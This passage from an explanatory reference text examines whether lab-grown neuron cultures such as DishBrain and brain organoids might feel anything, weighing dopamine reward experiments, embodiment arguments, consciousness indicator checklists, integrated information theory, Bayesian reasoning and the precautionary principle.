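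| Acetylcholine | Basal forebrain, below the front of the cortex | Supports attention, learning and waking |

These groups of cells are small but have wide effects. The human locus coeruleus has only tens of thousands of neurons, yet their fibres reach almost all of the cortex. Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, explain that fibres can also release serotonin away from synapses. It then spreads through the surrounding fluid, so relatively few neurons influence many others.

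DishBrain has almost none of the cells that release neuromodulators. Kagan and colleagues report that their quicker method of producing human neurons typically yields a high proportion of glutamate-releasing cells. The mouse cultures came from the cortex, which receives fibres from the modulating cells but does not contain them, apart from some acetylcholine-producing neurons in rodents. But cortical neurons have receptors for neuromodulators, so they can respond if someone adds the chemicals, as the mouse cultures did when researchers gave them a mixture associated with waking.

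No single modulator seems to be necessary for feeling. People with advanced Parkinson's disease have lost most of the dopamine cells in the substantia nigra but still feel pain, fear and pleasure. Losing all four modulators at once would probably leave a person unconscious, but we would expect that even if the modulators only kept the cortex awake. Sinmez and colleagues point out that artificial networks can use similar spreading signals to learn, so this kind of signalling does not by itself show that a system feels anything.

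### Dopamine as a reward

FinalSpark, the Swiss company that rents out organoids, has tested dopamine as a training signal. In *Open and remotely accessible Neuroplatform for research in wetware computing*, Jordan, Kutter and colleagues (2024) added dopamine in an inactive form that ultraviolet light releases. A program pulsed the eight electrodes under an organoid one after another and counted the spikes that followed. If the same pulses produced more spikes than before, the program switched on the light for 0.8 seconds. Over 240 rounds in five hours, the spike count generally rose. In New Atlas' *Living brain-cell biocomputers are now training on dopamine*, the company's co-founder Fred Jordan describes the dopamine release as a way to "reward" the organoid.

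Jordan and colleagues acknowledge that a single experiment cannot show that the dopamine caused the increase. The firing might have drifted upwards anyway, or the light might have affected the cells. The timing is also a problem, because the rounds came about 75 seconds apart, while replacing the liquid beneath the organoids takes about 11 minutes at the pumping rate the paper gives. Some dopamine may therefore have remained through several later rounds, so that it was present after weak responses as well as strong ones. A yoked control would show whether the link between response and reward mattered.

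Even a successful version would not show that the organoid enjoyed anything. *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns*, which proposes rewarding organoids with glucose or dopamine, describes dopamine as a transmitter that generates pleasurable sensations. But in 1998 Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson reported that rats with almost no dopamine left in the relevant brain areas still responded to the taste of sugar with the same facial movements as normal rats, although they no longer sought food. Berridge concluded that dopamine mainly makes animals want things and contributes little to liking them. Facial movements are weak evidence of pleasure, but people can report it directly. In 2005 Halina Sienkiewicz-Jarosz and colleagues found that people with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, rated sweet solutions about as pleasant as healthy people did.

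Dopamine can also change the behaviour of a single cell. In 1993 Larry Stein and colleagues applied it to individual neurons in slices of rat hippocampus. A neuron produced more bursts of spikes when dopamine immediately followed a burst, but not when the dopamine was unrelated to the bursts. It would be strange to conclude that the neuron felt pleasure. An organoid that fired more when dopamine followed its firing could be showing the same effect in many cells at once.

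Organoids can also learn without dopamine. UC Santa Cruz's *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026) describes how the mouse organoids were trained to balance a simulated pole. When their recent performance had not improved, a learning program chose which neurons to stimulate between attempts. The organoids reached the required standard 46% of the time, compared with 4.5% when the stimulation was random. Keith Hengen, a biologist not involved in the work, noted that the tissue had "no dopamine, no sensory experience, no body to sustain, no goals to pursue". He concluded that cortical tissue can adapt without the support researchers usually assume it needs.

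Laboratories can also grow tissue that makes its own dopamine. *Rapid generation of ventral A9-like dopaminergic neurons from patterned iPSCs* reports organoids whose dopamine neurons fired about three times a second after seven weeks. In *Advanced neural activity mapping in brain organoids via field potential imaging*, a low dose of L-dopa, which neurons convert into dopamine, reduced activity in about 10% of the cells in midbrain organoids, while higher doses increased activity across the network. But an animal's dopamine neurons receive signals about what has just happened to the animal. If an organoid's dopamine neurons fire at the same rate whatever happens, the dopamine carries no information about success or failure. Tissue that released its own dopamine when it obtained something it needed would be a more serious candidate for valence than tissue that receives dopamine through a lamp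 controlled by a program.

### The stress response

When an animal is in danger, nerves from the spinal cord make the inner part of its adrenal glands, which sit above the kidneys, release adrenaline within seconds, and its heart beats faster. A slower response begins in the hypothalamus, which releases a hormone into small blood vessels that lead to the pituitary gland just below it. The pituitary then releases another hormone, ACTH, into the bloodstream, and this makes the outer part of the adrenal glands release cortisol. Cortisol raises blood sugar and eventually shuts the response down by acting on the hypothalamus and pituitary.

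Cortisol usually peaks 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins, long after a person first feels afraid, so a rise in cortisol cannot start the fear. The presence of a stress hormone also doesn't show that anything is distressed. One of the nutrient mixtures Kagan and colleagues used includes B27, a standard supplement that contains corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats and mice. It is there to help the neurons survive. Sinmez and colleagues note that even in whole animals, cortisol and heart rate show that the body is under strain, but not how the animal experiences it.

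In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that an emotion is the perception of changes in one's own body, so that we feel afraid because we tremble. If he was right, people who lose these bodily changes, or can no longer sense them, should lose much of their emotion. George Hohmann interviewed 25 men with spinal cord injuries in 1966, and many reported weaker anger and fear, especially those with injuries higher on the cord. But in 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues found that people with such injuries still had intense emotions, some stronger than before. People with pure autonomic failure gradually lose the nerves that control heart rate, sweating and blood pressure, and in 2001 Hugo Critchley and colleagues reported that these patients' emotions were slightly blunted.

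Drugs give similar results. In 1994 Larry Cahill and colleagues gave volunteers propranolol, which blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline, before telling them an illustrated story about a boy's accident. They found the story as emotional as a placebo group did, but a week later they remembered its upsetting part less well. Adrenaline itself also has limited effects. When Gregorio Marañón injected it into 210 people in 1924, most noticed only physical changes, such as a pounding heart. Many of the others said they felt "as if" they were afraid, without being afraid of anything.

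Hormones and bodily arousal therefore seem to shape feelings and fix them in memory, but neither adrenaline nor a racing heart seems necessary for feeling. A culture's lack of adrenal glands is weak evidence that it cannot feel. However, all these patients kept other links between body and brain. After a spinal injury, for example, the vagus nerve still carries signals from the heart and gut, and hormones still reach the brain in the blood. These cases don't show whether a brain could feel if it had never been connected to a body.

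### Feeling as a way of looking after a body

The connection between brain and body is central to Damasio's and Seth's accounts of feeling. Damasio thinks feelings let an organism sense how well its body is doing and act before something goes badly wrong. A hungry person, for example, can eat before their energy runs dangerously low. Seth argues in *Being You* (2021) that the brain controls the body by predicting its internal state, and that emotions are how we experience these predictions.

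Cultured neurons have no body to regulate. At FinalSpark, the organoids' spikes do not control the equipment that maintains and monitors their surroundings. A pump moves 15 microlitres of liquid past the organoids each minute, and a program regularly replaces some of the old liquid with fresh liquid. Sensors record the incubator's temperature, oxygen and carbon dioxide, and cameras detect changes in acidity from the liquid's colour.

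Outside support does not by itself prevent feeling, however. A patient in intensive care may still be frightened or in pain while machines ventilate their lungs, filter their blood and control their temperature. Damasio and Seth can reply that the patient's brain still receives signals from the body and has circuits for regulating it. The problem for a culture is therefore that it seems to have no circuits that represent the state of a body and act to correct it, rather than that it depends on an incubator.

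A defender of culture sentience could answer that the cells are alive. Every neuron takes in nutrients, makes proteins and spends energy on pumping charged atoms across its membrane, and it dies if these processes stop. This distinguishes it from an ordinary computer. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, observe that a phone suffers no lasting consequence when its battery runs out, because it works again once charged. Restoring the energy supply a day later would not revive a neuron. Seth also stresses that self-maintenance in living things extends down to individual cells.

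DishBrain's neurons are alive, but so are skin cells in a dish and the kidney cells that Kagan and colleagues used as a control. If metabolism were enough for feeling, these cells would feel too. Damasio and Seth describe a nervous system whose activity represents and regulates the state of the whole organism. DishBrain's play does not affect even its own cells' supplies.

A network's activity can affect its survival. In 2008 Heiko Luhmann's laboratory reported that silencing cultured cortex from newborn mice made more of its neurons die. But this effect was in developing cells, and it does not require a network to detect that something is wrong and correct it.

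Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, also think that living tissue is not enough. They distinguish weak embodiment, in which engineers attach sensors and motors to a controller, from strong embodiment, in which the system's own metabolism produces and sustains its parts. Nasuto had helped to build a mobile robot controlled by cultured rat neurons through an electrode chip. Bishop and Nasuto report that it showed no sign of agency or understanding, and argue that the neurons lacked the hormones, metabolism and body that give neural activity its significance in an animal. The robot illustrates their view but doesn't prove it, because they don't say what evidence of experience it could have shown. The culture also lacked a midbrain and normal cortical layers, and under other theories the absence of these structures would explain the result.

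Researchers could use existing equipment to give a culture some control over its own supplies. FinalSpark's customers can read spikes and control pumps with the same programming tools, so a short program could speed up the pumps whenever a certain firing pattern appeared. For this to count as regulation, a shortage would also have to make that pattern more likely. Even then it might be only a reflex, like the control of blood pressure, but the culture's activity would for the first time help to keep it alive.

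### Croxford and Bayne's two constraints

A body might also matter because it shapes how a brain develops. Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, make this argument about "disembodied" organoids, which receive no sensory input and control no movement. They propose two constraints that they think most theories of consciousness should accept, so that their argument doesn't rely on any one theory.

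According to the embodiment constraint, a brain has no real chance of supporting consciousness unless it has "a history of embodiment and sensorimotor interaction". Croxford and Bayne point out that every system we know to be conscious has such a history. They compare consciousness to reading. A creature that had never encountered text might conceivably be able to read, but in practice only those with long experience of words can. They also cite people born with cataracts in both eyes, who have lasting trouble with fine detail and shapes if surgeons remove the cataracts after the age of ten. People who develop cataracts as adults, by contrast, can regain normal sight even decades later.

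Croxford and Bayne do not count dreams as a counterexample, because the constraint concerns the brain's history, not its activity during the dream.

The cataract cases show that early experience shapes what a person can see, but these people still see something, so the cases support a weaker claim than the one Croxford and Bayne need. All known conscious systems share many features besides embodiment, including evolved brains, so we cannot tell from their common history which feature matters. In 2000 Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman who was born without forearms or legs and vividly felt the missing limbs. Her case suggests that feeling a body part does not always require having used it, although she had other body parts and had seen other people's limbs. Wood and colleagues think it is premature to dismiss organoid consciousness on the ground that organoids lack a body and do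 not interact with an environment.

Croxford and Bayne's representationalist constraint is that "only representational systems are candidates for being conscious." They argue that on most theories, an experience represents something, as seeing a red cup represents a cup. A physical pattern is a representation only if something uses it as one. Seaweed that happens to form the word "dragon" on a beach represents nothing unless someone reads it. Croxford and Bayne doubt that anything in an isolated organoid uses the organoid's activity as a representation.

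They apply the same point to Merker's theory and disagree with Birch about what follows from it. A midbrain organoid without a body might be active, but it would lack the signals about needs and surroundings that Merker's model combines. This is a good objection to the claim that a working midbrain is enough for experience on Merker's theory. The objection is weaker for an organoid that receives such signals through a chip.

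Croxford and Bayne accept that some theories, including integrated information theory, conflict with their constraints. They reply that such theories may also imply that thermostats are conscious, so the mere fact that a theory allows for organoid consciousness is too weak a reason for precautions.

### Whether DishBrain's paddle is a body

Croxford and Bayne's main argument against consciousness in organoids does not apply to DishBrain, because DishBrain receives signals and its firing has effects. They exempt organoids with a robotic or computer interface, and say there may be a strong case for precautions with such systems. The same reasoning applies to a flat culture like DishBrain, although the exemption is not evidence that DishBrain is conscious.

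DishBrain satisfies the embodiment constraint only weakly. In the feedback experiment, the cultures played for three 20-minute sessions a day over three days, or three hours in all, and they started after the cells had already formed a network. In a fetus, by contrast, the brain and body develop together. Later cultures, which steered towards food on a grid, played for an average of about 150 hours each. It is unknown whether such practice can organise a network as a body does, and DishBrain's cultures appeared to start again at each session.

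DishBrain has a better claim to meet the representationalist constraint. Kagan and colleagues found that firing in the sensory and motor regions was more strongly correlated during play than at rest. If the motor neurons responded to activity that tracked the ball, and their response helped the paddle reach it, then part of the culture was arguably using that activity as a sign of the ball's position. But Croxford and Bayne regard laptops and self-driving cars as clearly representational, so meeting the constraint would not distinguish DishBrain from such machines.

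Whether the simulated paddle is a body depends on what embodiment means. For Kagan and colleagues, closed-loop feedback provides "embodiment" because the culture receives information about the effects of its own activity. The review *From microelectrode arrays to all-optical and multimodal neural interfaces* adopts this usage, calling such cultures "embodied adaptive systems". But a thermostat connected to a heater also receives information about its own effects. Beaulieu and Kriegman think that being embodied means taking part in maintaining and changing one's own body, and that having a body or moving it is not enough.

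| What embodiment requires | Culture with a simulated paddle | Culture steering a robot | Culture controlling its own nutrient supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback from its own actions (Kagan and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the robot's sensors send signals back | Yes, if the supply affects its firing |
| A part in maintaining its own body (Beaulieu and Kriegman) | No | No | To a limited extent |
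| A body that its own metabolism produces and sustains (Bishop and Nasuto) | No | No | Only the cells themselves |

On the second and third definitions, replacing the paddle with a robot makes no difference. A robot has weight and takes up space, but the neurons in the incubator are unharmed if it breaks. Beaulieu and Kriegman allow that a program that cannot move through physical space could be more embodied than a walking robot. The paddle therefore falls short mainly because nothing that happens to it matters to the cells.

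The proposal to reward organoids with glucose would use something the cells need to survive, whereas dopamine from outside only alters how they respond. If an organoid had to perform well to get enough glucose, and its activity changed when glucose ran short, a simulated game could have real consequences for the tissue. Damasio and Seth think feeling serves to keep a body alive, and the organoid's activity would then be closer to serving that purpose. Researchers could also harm the organoid by letting it fail at the game.

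## Checking a neuron culture against the indicators of consciousness

The lack of a body counts heavily against a culture on Damasio's and Seth's accounts of feeling, but hardly at all on some others. How much the lack of a brainstem or of loops between cortex and thalamus matters also depends on the theory. No experiment has settled which theory is right, so anyone judging an unfamiliar system has to either pick one or use several. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Butlin, Long and colleagues, 2023) uses several. It lists 14 "indicator properties", features that theories tie to experience, and proposes that a system with more of them is a better candidate for consciousness. DishBrain clearly has only two, and both are common in ordinary software.

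### How the method works

Butlin and colleagues designed the method for AI systems, and it rests on three assumptions. The first is computational functionalism, the view that performing the right kind of computation is necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the system is made of. Butlin and colleagues disagree about how likely this is, but adopt it as a working hypothesis. The second is that neuroscience has made real progress in identifying which functions accompany experience. The third is that it is better to examine how an AI system works than how it behaves, because such a system can learn to imitate people while working in a very different way.

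Confidence that a system is conscious depends on how closely its processes resemble those in a theory, how good the evidence for the theory is, and how likely functionalism is to be true. Simon and Long, in *How to Tell Whether an AI Is Conscious*, describe the indicators as a checklist on which more ticks justify more confidence. But some ticks count for less than others. Butlin and colleagues think some features may be necessary for consciousness and still do little to make it likely.

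The journal version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), has a slightly different group of authors, which now includes Tim Bayne, who co-wrote the case against organoid consciousness discussed earlier. It draws on the same families of theories, but its summary leaves more room for additions by referring to future theories as well as existing ones. The summary also presents functionalist theories as a leading example of theories with testable implications for AI.

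### What changes when the system is alive

Any doubt about functionalism makes a computer less likely to be conscious, since experience may require something that only living things have. This doubt doesn't count against neurons in the same way, because if experience depends on biology, DishBrain has at least some of the biology required.

The list omits some features only because they would be of little use in assessing AI. One is physical recurrence, in which a neuron's signal travels round a loop and affects the same neuron again. Software usually imitates this by repeating the same operations in successive steps, and this repetition is all the list requires. Neurons in a dish have the physical loops. Butlin and colleagues also set aside a biological version of recurrent processing theory, on which loops matter because they engage receptors that help synapses to change. Cultured cortical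 neurons have such receptors, so a culture would be a stronger candidate for consciousness under the biological version than under the computational one.

Butlin and colleagues also left unlimited associative learning off their list of indicators. Ginsburg and Jablonka proposed this kind of learning as a sign that an animal is conscious. It includes learning about new and compound stimuli, linking associations into chains, learning across a gap in time, and quickly revising the value of something. Butlin and colleagues worried that an AI system might learn in these ways through mechanisms quite different from an animal's. That worry is weaker for living neurons, but DishBrain's task required none of these abilities.

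A culture is also harder to inspect than a program. Engineers can know an AI system's design and training without knowing what it has learned. DishBrain's design is mostly unknown too, because the cells formed their own connections.

Birch has objected to judging animals by theories of human consciousness. Evidence from people may show that a process is enough for experience in a human brain, but not how much simpler the process can be before experience disappears. Butlin and colleagues accept that this limits their method. They reply that researchers can also consider how closely an animal species is related to us and how complex its behaviour is, but have no such guide for AI. A culture is more like an AI system than an animal in this respect, because its cells lack the organisation that closely related animals usually share.

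### The theories behind the list

**Recurrent processing theory**, which the neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed, is mainly about vision. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas, which pick out features such as edges and colours. If the signals are strong enough, later areas send signals back to earlier ones, and this exchange combines the features into an organised scene. According to Lamme, the forward sweep is unconscious and the exchange produces the experience. His evidence includes masking experiments, in which people fail to see a brief image because another quickly follows it, although the first still sets off a forward sweep.

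According to **global workspace theory**, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars, the brain has many specialised systems that work in parallel and share a workspace. The workspace can hold only a little information at once, and whatever it holds becomes available to all the systems. On this theory, to be conscious of something is for it to be in the workspace. Someone planning a dinner, for example, may look in the fridge, remember what a guest dislikes and imagine how a dish will taste, while keeping the goal in mind.

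**Higher-order theories** hold that a conscious system must represent its own mental states. The list mainly follows one version, in which a monitoring mechanism classifies activity in perceptual areas as reflecting the world, imagination or noise, and a perception is conscious if the mechanism classifies it as reliable. In 2006, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham found that people identified shapes equally well under two masking conditions but reported seeing them more often in one than in the other. Supporters take this as evidence that experience can change without a change in performance, which they think global workspace theory cannot explain.

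**Attention schema theory** ties experience to the brain's simplified model of its own attention. **Predictive processing** describes the brain as constantly predicting its input and correcting its errors. It is more a general account of the mind than a theory of consciousness, but many researchers think such prediction may be necessary for experience. Several theories, including Merker's, support **agency and embodiment** as indicators.

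### The 14 indicators applied to DishBrain

The marks below are this reference's own application of the list, not Butlin and colleagues'. "Absent" means the culture appears to lack something the feature needs. "Unknown" means the feature is possible, but the Pong experiment did not show whether the culture had it.

| Theory | Indicator | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Recurrence in the systems that handle input | Present | Neurons excite one another in loops |
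| Recurrent processing | Organised, integrated perception | Absent | The input describes one ball, so there is no scene to organise |
| Global workspace | Specialised systems working in parallel | Absent | The regions differ only in how the software uses them |
| Global workspace | A limited workspace, with attention selecting what enters | Absent | No specialised systems compete to enter one |
| Global workspace | Broadcast to all the systems | Absent | There is no workspace to broadcast from |
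| Global workspace | Attention that depends on the system's state and can call on systems in turn | Absent | Requires the three features above |
| Higher-order | Perception that is noisy or partly generated from within | Present | Neurons fire spontaneously as well as in response to pulses |
| Higher-order | Monitoring that tells reliable perception from noise | Unknown | No test of whether any cells do this |
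| Higher-order | Action guided by a general system of beliefs | Absent | One signal controls one kind of movement |
| Higher-order | Sparse, smooth coding of qualities | Unknown | The pulse rate varies smoothly, but the cells' responses may not |
| Attention schema | A model that predicts and helps control attention | Absent | No known attention to model |
| Predictive processing | Predictive coding of input | Unknown | The entropy results are ambiguous |
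| Agency | Learning from feedback to pursue goals, especially competing ones | Partial | Some learning from feedback, but no competing goals |
| Embodiment | A model of how outputs affect inputs | Unknown | Simply reacting to the ball could explain the play |

The two features marked "present" are among those that Butlin and colleagues think may do little on their own to make consciousness more likely. A recurrent program that learned Pong would match or beat DishBrain on several rows. Butlin and colleagues think typical programs that learn from reward meet a reasonable standard of agency, and the usual kind of artificial neural network represents its inputs smoothly. Anyone who thinks DishBrain is more likely than such a program to feel something therefore needs a reason that is not on the list, such as its cells being alive.

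Some of the marks are open to dispute. Montoya and Montoya consider recurrence in DishBrain very limited because it has no cortical layers or complex areas. It does lack the exchange between higher and lower visual areas that Lamme describes, but the list of indicators requires less than that. Montoya and Montoya also suggest that following the ball could count as a minimal form of attention, but attention in global workspace theory selects among competing signals, and DishBrain had only one object to follow.

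It is also hard to tell whether a culture has specialised systems. Butlin and colleagues allow systems to become specialised through training, so regions of a culture could in principle qualify. But DishBrain's researchers assigned roles to its regions, and the tissue itself may not have developed any specialisation. Owen and colleagues point out that scientists identify specialised areas of the brain by linking them to what a person does, as they link Broca's area to speech. Isolated tissue produces much less behaviour that its regions could be linked to. Bursts that spread across a culture would count as broadcasting only if they carried particular information to several systems that used it in different ways.

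Experiments could settle some of the unknowns. Researchers could look for predictive coding by sending a regular series of pulses and leaving one out. A network that had predicted the missing pulse should respond to the gap, though researchers would need to rule out a simpler rebound, in which neurons fire because stimulation has stopped. They could look for a model of how outputs affect inputs by recording the pulses from a game and replaying them later, so that the culture's firing no longer moved the paddle. A culture that had learned to predict the effects of its own firing should respond differently to the replay, while a culture that had never controlled the paddle should not.

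Adding up the table into a score of two and a half out of 14 would be a mistake. Chella (2026), in *Sentient AI in robots and agents*, recommends grading each feature separately, from no positive evidence up to experiments that show which mechanism is responsible, and not adding up the grades. He also gives less weight to a feature that outside software produces, which is a good reason not to count the "sensory" and "motor" regions, which exist mainly in DishBrain's software.

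Even if a culture met every indicator, the moral question would remain partly open, because the indicators concern whether it has experiences, not whether those experiences feel good or bad (their valence). Chella treats evidence about valence separately and warns that a reward signal is not a feeling. For evidence of an unpleasant feeling, a researcher would need to find a state that affected several of the system's functions the way such a feeling does, and even that would not prove that the system felt it.

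### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory is not on the list because its standard form conflicts with functionalism. Giulio Tononi, the neuroscientist who proposed the theory, holds that a computer could run the same algorithm as a human brain and not be conscious, because consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. Neurons in a culture affect one another directly, so the theory readily applies to them.

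Integrated information theory starts from supposed features of every experience, such as being specific and unified, and infers what a physical system must be like to have an experience. The system's parts must together constrain its past and future states in a way they would not if separated. Φ (phi) measures how much they do this.

Here is a simplified example, close to an early version of the measure. Two cells, A and B, are each either firing or silent, and at every step each copies the other's previous state. If A is now firing and B is silent, then B was firing and A was silent one step earlier. The pair's present state therefore identifies one of four possible earlier states, which is 2 bits of information. A's present state alone gives no information about A's earlier state, and the same is true of B, so the whole carries 2 − 0 = 2 bits more than its parts. If each cell instead copies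 its own previous state, the pair still carries 2 bits, but each cell carries 1 bit on its own, so the whole adds 2 − (1 + 1) = 0 bits.

If A starts off firing and B silent, exactly one cell fires at each step in both cases. The amount of firing is the same, but the integrated information (Φ) is 2 bits in one case and none in the other, so firing rates cannot establish that Φ is above zero. Montoya and Montoya nevertheless infer from the firing of DishBrain's cells that its Φ is above zero, and conclude that it could be conscious, without calculating Φ. They may well be right about Φ, because cultured neurons influence one another in both directions.

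Φ cannot currently be calculated for a culture. The calculation requires finding the division of the system that loses the least information, and *n* parts can be split into two groups in 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways. Ten parts give 511 ways, while the 1,024 sites that DishBrain's chip can record at once give about 10³⁰⁸. Researchers would also have to know how the culture behaves from every possible starting state. The perturbational complexity index is a practical substitute in patients, but it does not measure Φ.

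A Φ value above zero would mean little on its own because, as Owen and colleagues note, the theory allows for minimal consciousness in something as simple as a single photodiode, a component that detects light. According to the theory, consciousness comes in degrees, and where groups of cells overlap, only the group with the highest Φ is conscious. The conscious part of a dish might therefore be a small cluster of cells, or there might be many such clusters. Supporters hope the structure of integrated information will eventually show what an experience is like, which researchers would need to know to tell whether it was painful.

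The theory is also unusually controversial. In 2023, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling it pseudoscience, although other critics thought the label was unfair.

### Theories on which a small network might be enough

Recurrent processing theory is a "local" theory, which holds that activity in a limited area of the brain can be enough for an experience. The neuroscientist Semir Zeki has proposed one of the boldest local theories. Different parts of the visual cortex specialise in colour and in motion, and in 1997 Konstantinos Moutoussis and Zeki reported that people become aware of a change in colour slightly before a simultaneous change in motion. Zeki concluded that each area produces its own "micro-consciousness" and that the unified experience of a scene comes later.

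If a patch of cortex can produce an experience of colour by itself, perhaps a patch in a dish could too. Global theories would rule this out because they require activity in many areas. Supporters of local theories argue that this widespread activity often reflects reporting an experience rather than having it. They also cite studies of brain damage and stimulation as evidence that people can see without the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, though other researchers dispute this.

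Even if they are right, the evidence shows only that some parts of the brain are unnecessary for certain experiences. It comes from awake people whose visual areas have normal layers and a lifetime of visual input. Butlin and colleagues note that recurrent processing theory may leave open whether further background conditions must be met. They doubt that activity in visual areas kept alive in a dish would be enough for experience, and DishBrain's neurons were never part of a visual area.

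Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, ask whether even single cells might have some form of experience. They object that scientists call a change in behaviour "learning" in an animal but only "adaptation" in a slime mould. They think researchers should judge a system by how it responds, not by its origin or material. This standard would strengthen the case for experience in DishBrain and in slime moulds equally. It also relies on behaviour, which Butlin and colleagues think is an unsafe guide when systems work very differently. The objection is fair, but using the same word for both cases does not show that either involves experience.

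### What a feature does to the odds

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives a way to calculate how much a feature should matter:

new odds = old odds × P(feature if conscious) / P(feature if not conscious)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding a feature in a conscious system divided by the probability of finding it in one that isn't conscious. Suppose someone starts with odds of 1 to 99 that a culture is conscious, a probability of 1%, and then finds a feature that is three times as likely in conscious systems as in others. The odds rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 2.9%, so consciousness is still very unlikely.

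A second feature with the same ratio triples the odds again, to 9 to 99 (8.3%), only if the two features are independent both among conscious systems and among systems that are not conscious. Features on the list often overlap. For example, Butlin and colleagues state that a system with predictive coding must also have recurrence and perception partly generated from within. Finding those two after counting predictive coding adds no evidence, because every system with predictive coding has them whether or not it is conscious.

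Most overlaps are only partial. Suppose that, among systems with the first feature, 90% of the conscious ones and 75% of the others also have the second. The second feature's likelihood ratio is then 90/75, or 1.2, which raises the odds of consciousness from 3:99 to 3.6:99, a probability of about 3.5%.

Missing features also change the odds. If a feature occurs in 60% of conscious systems and 20% of others, its ratio is three. It is absent from 40% of conscious systems and 80% of others, so if the odds were 1 to 99, not finding it halves them to 1 to 198. Overlap matters here too. DishBrain lacks all four global workspace features, but the later ones build on the earlier ones. Halving the odds four times would give 1 to 1,584, which exaggerates the evidence because a system without the first feature could not have the others.

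The ratios and starting odds are all invented. Someone who began at 1 to 9,999 would reach only 0.03% after finding a feature with a ratio of three. The starting odds should also reflect how likely a person thinks each theory is. Suppose they give integrated information theory a 5% chance of being true and are sure that, if it is, DishBrain has some experience. Their probability that DishBrain has experience must then be at least 5%, whatever the other theories imply, so they cannot consistently start at 1%. For a culture, the answer may therefore depend more on how likely someone thinks the most permissive theories are than on the 14 marks in the table.

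### Calibration and transfer

Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*, raises two objections to the numbers such a method produces. One is that nobody can check their calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecast a 30% chance of rain, which can be checked by recording whether it rained. Checking whether 3% of the AI systems rated at 3% are conscious would require knowing independently which of them are conscious, and researchers have not established this for any AI system.

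Koch accepts that people may still have good reasons for the probabilities they assign. He notes that a perfect test is not always necessary, because researchers can sometimes compare several methods that they partly trust. But for AI, there are no cases agreed to be conscious on which to compare the methods. The same objection applies to neuron cultures, since no dish is known to be conscious. Hartung and colleagues say that measures of consciousness will need comparative validation before they mean much in organoids.

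Koch's other objection is that a feature that reliably accompanied experience in every brain might not do so in a computer, since theories of consciousness rest on evidence from people and animals. Functionalism could justify extending this evidence to computers, but only if the feature is a sign that the computer has preserved the organisation that matters and not just something that resembles it, and evidence from brains cannot establish that it is.

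He suggests testing the step by comparing systems that differ from brains in three respects: what they are made of, how their parts affect one another, and how their activity unfolds over time. He gives DishBrain as one example of a system to compare, but does not claim that it is closer to consciousness than a computer is. If a feature behaved differently as these properties varied, there would be less reason to rely on it outside the brain. If it behaved the same way, it would pass a necessary test, but this would not show that it still accompanied experience.

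The indicators of consciousness are easier to transfer to cultured neurons than to computers as far as material is concerned, because someone who doubts that silicon can support experience has no such doubt about cortical cells. But DishBrain's wiring and activity may be less like a brain's than those of some computer models, since its cells connected at random and cortical cultures tend to fire in bursts separated by pauses. The cerebellum and spinal cord also show that a feature such as recurrence or learning is not good evidence of experience merely because it occurs in neurons.

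Milford and colleagues distinguish creature consciousness, which is roughly being awake and able to have experiences, from state consciousness, which is having a particular experience. Many of the experiments behind the theories compare images that awake people see with images they miss. These experiments may reveal which feature makes an already conscious person experience an image, but they do not show that the same feature would produce experience in tissue that may never have been conscious, even if its cells are alive.

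Drugs that act on a brain can act on the same receptors in cultured neurons. Researchers could therefore measure how an anaesthetic changes the recurrent activity that follows a stimulus in a person, then give a culture the same concentration. If the activity changed very differently in the culture, recurrence there would be poor evidence of experience. A matching change would make it stronger evidence, but would not show that the culture had any experience, since anaesthetics also suppress activity in the spinal cord.

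## How a small chance of suffering should count

Nobody can yet test whether a neuron culture feels anything, so its makers have to decide how to treat it without knowing. They may hurt a culture that can suffer by treating it as mere tissue, or give up useful research to protect one that feels nothing. Żuradzki (2021), in *Against the Precautionary Approach to Moral Status*, calls these errors the under-attribution and over-attribution of moral status, and thinks many writers on brain organoids consider only the first.

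The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy, is one way to deal with such uncertainty. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures to prevent it.

Past mistakes about sentience suggest why someone might extend the principle to cultured neurons. Birch describes Kate Bainbridge, who fell ill with an inflammation of the brain and spinal cord at 26. For about five months she slept and woke but did not respond to anyone, and her clinicians presumed she was unconscious. After she recovered, she described the pain and terror of having her mouth suctioned. Doctors also once believed that newborn babies felt no pain (Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Earp, 2025, *When to create embryos or organoids for research*). These cases show how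 bad the results of failing to recognise sentience can be, but they involved people with whole human brains, so they don't show how likely that mistake is with neurons in a dish.

### A deliberately low bar

In *Neural Organoids and the Precautionary Principle*, Birch and Browning (2021) propose that an organoid should receive proportionate protection if it contains structures or mechanisms that are sufficient for conscious experience in humans according to any serious and credible theory. They deliberately set a low threshold. In their view, Merker's midbrain theory has few supporters and fairly weak evidence, but an organoid with a working midbrain of the kind he describes would still qualify because nobody can rule the theory out.

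Birch and Browning look to structures because the best evidence in animals is behavioural, and an organoid can provide little or none of it. If an injured animal learns to give itself painkillers, for example, that is some evidence that it feels pain. Koplin and Savulescu had suggested that organoids need no extra protection until they resemble the brain of a 20-week fetus, while other researchers would treat fetuses as potentially sentient from 12 weeks. Birch and Browning advise against relying on such comparisons because they consider all these dates too uncertain to guide organoid research. Flat cultures also have no equivalent fetal age.

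The word "proportionate" limits what the rule requires. Birch and Browning want researchers to weigh harms against benefits and to avoid using possibly sentient tissue where a simpler model would do. According to Browning and Veit (2023), Federico Zilio and Andrea Lavazza go further and recommend acting as if such systems were conscious. Taken literally, this would mean treating a culture with a one-in-a-million chance of consciousness the same as one with an even chance.

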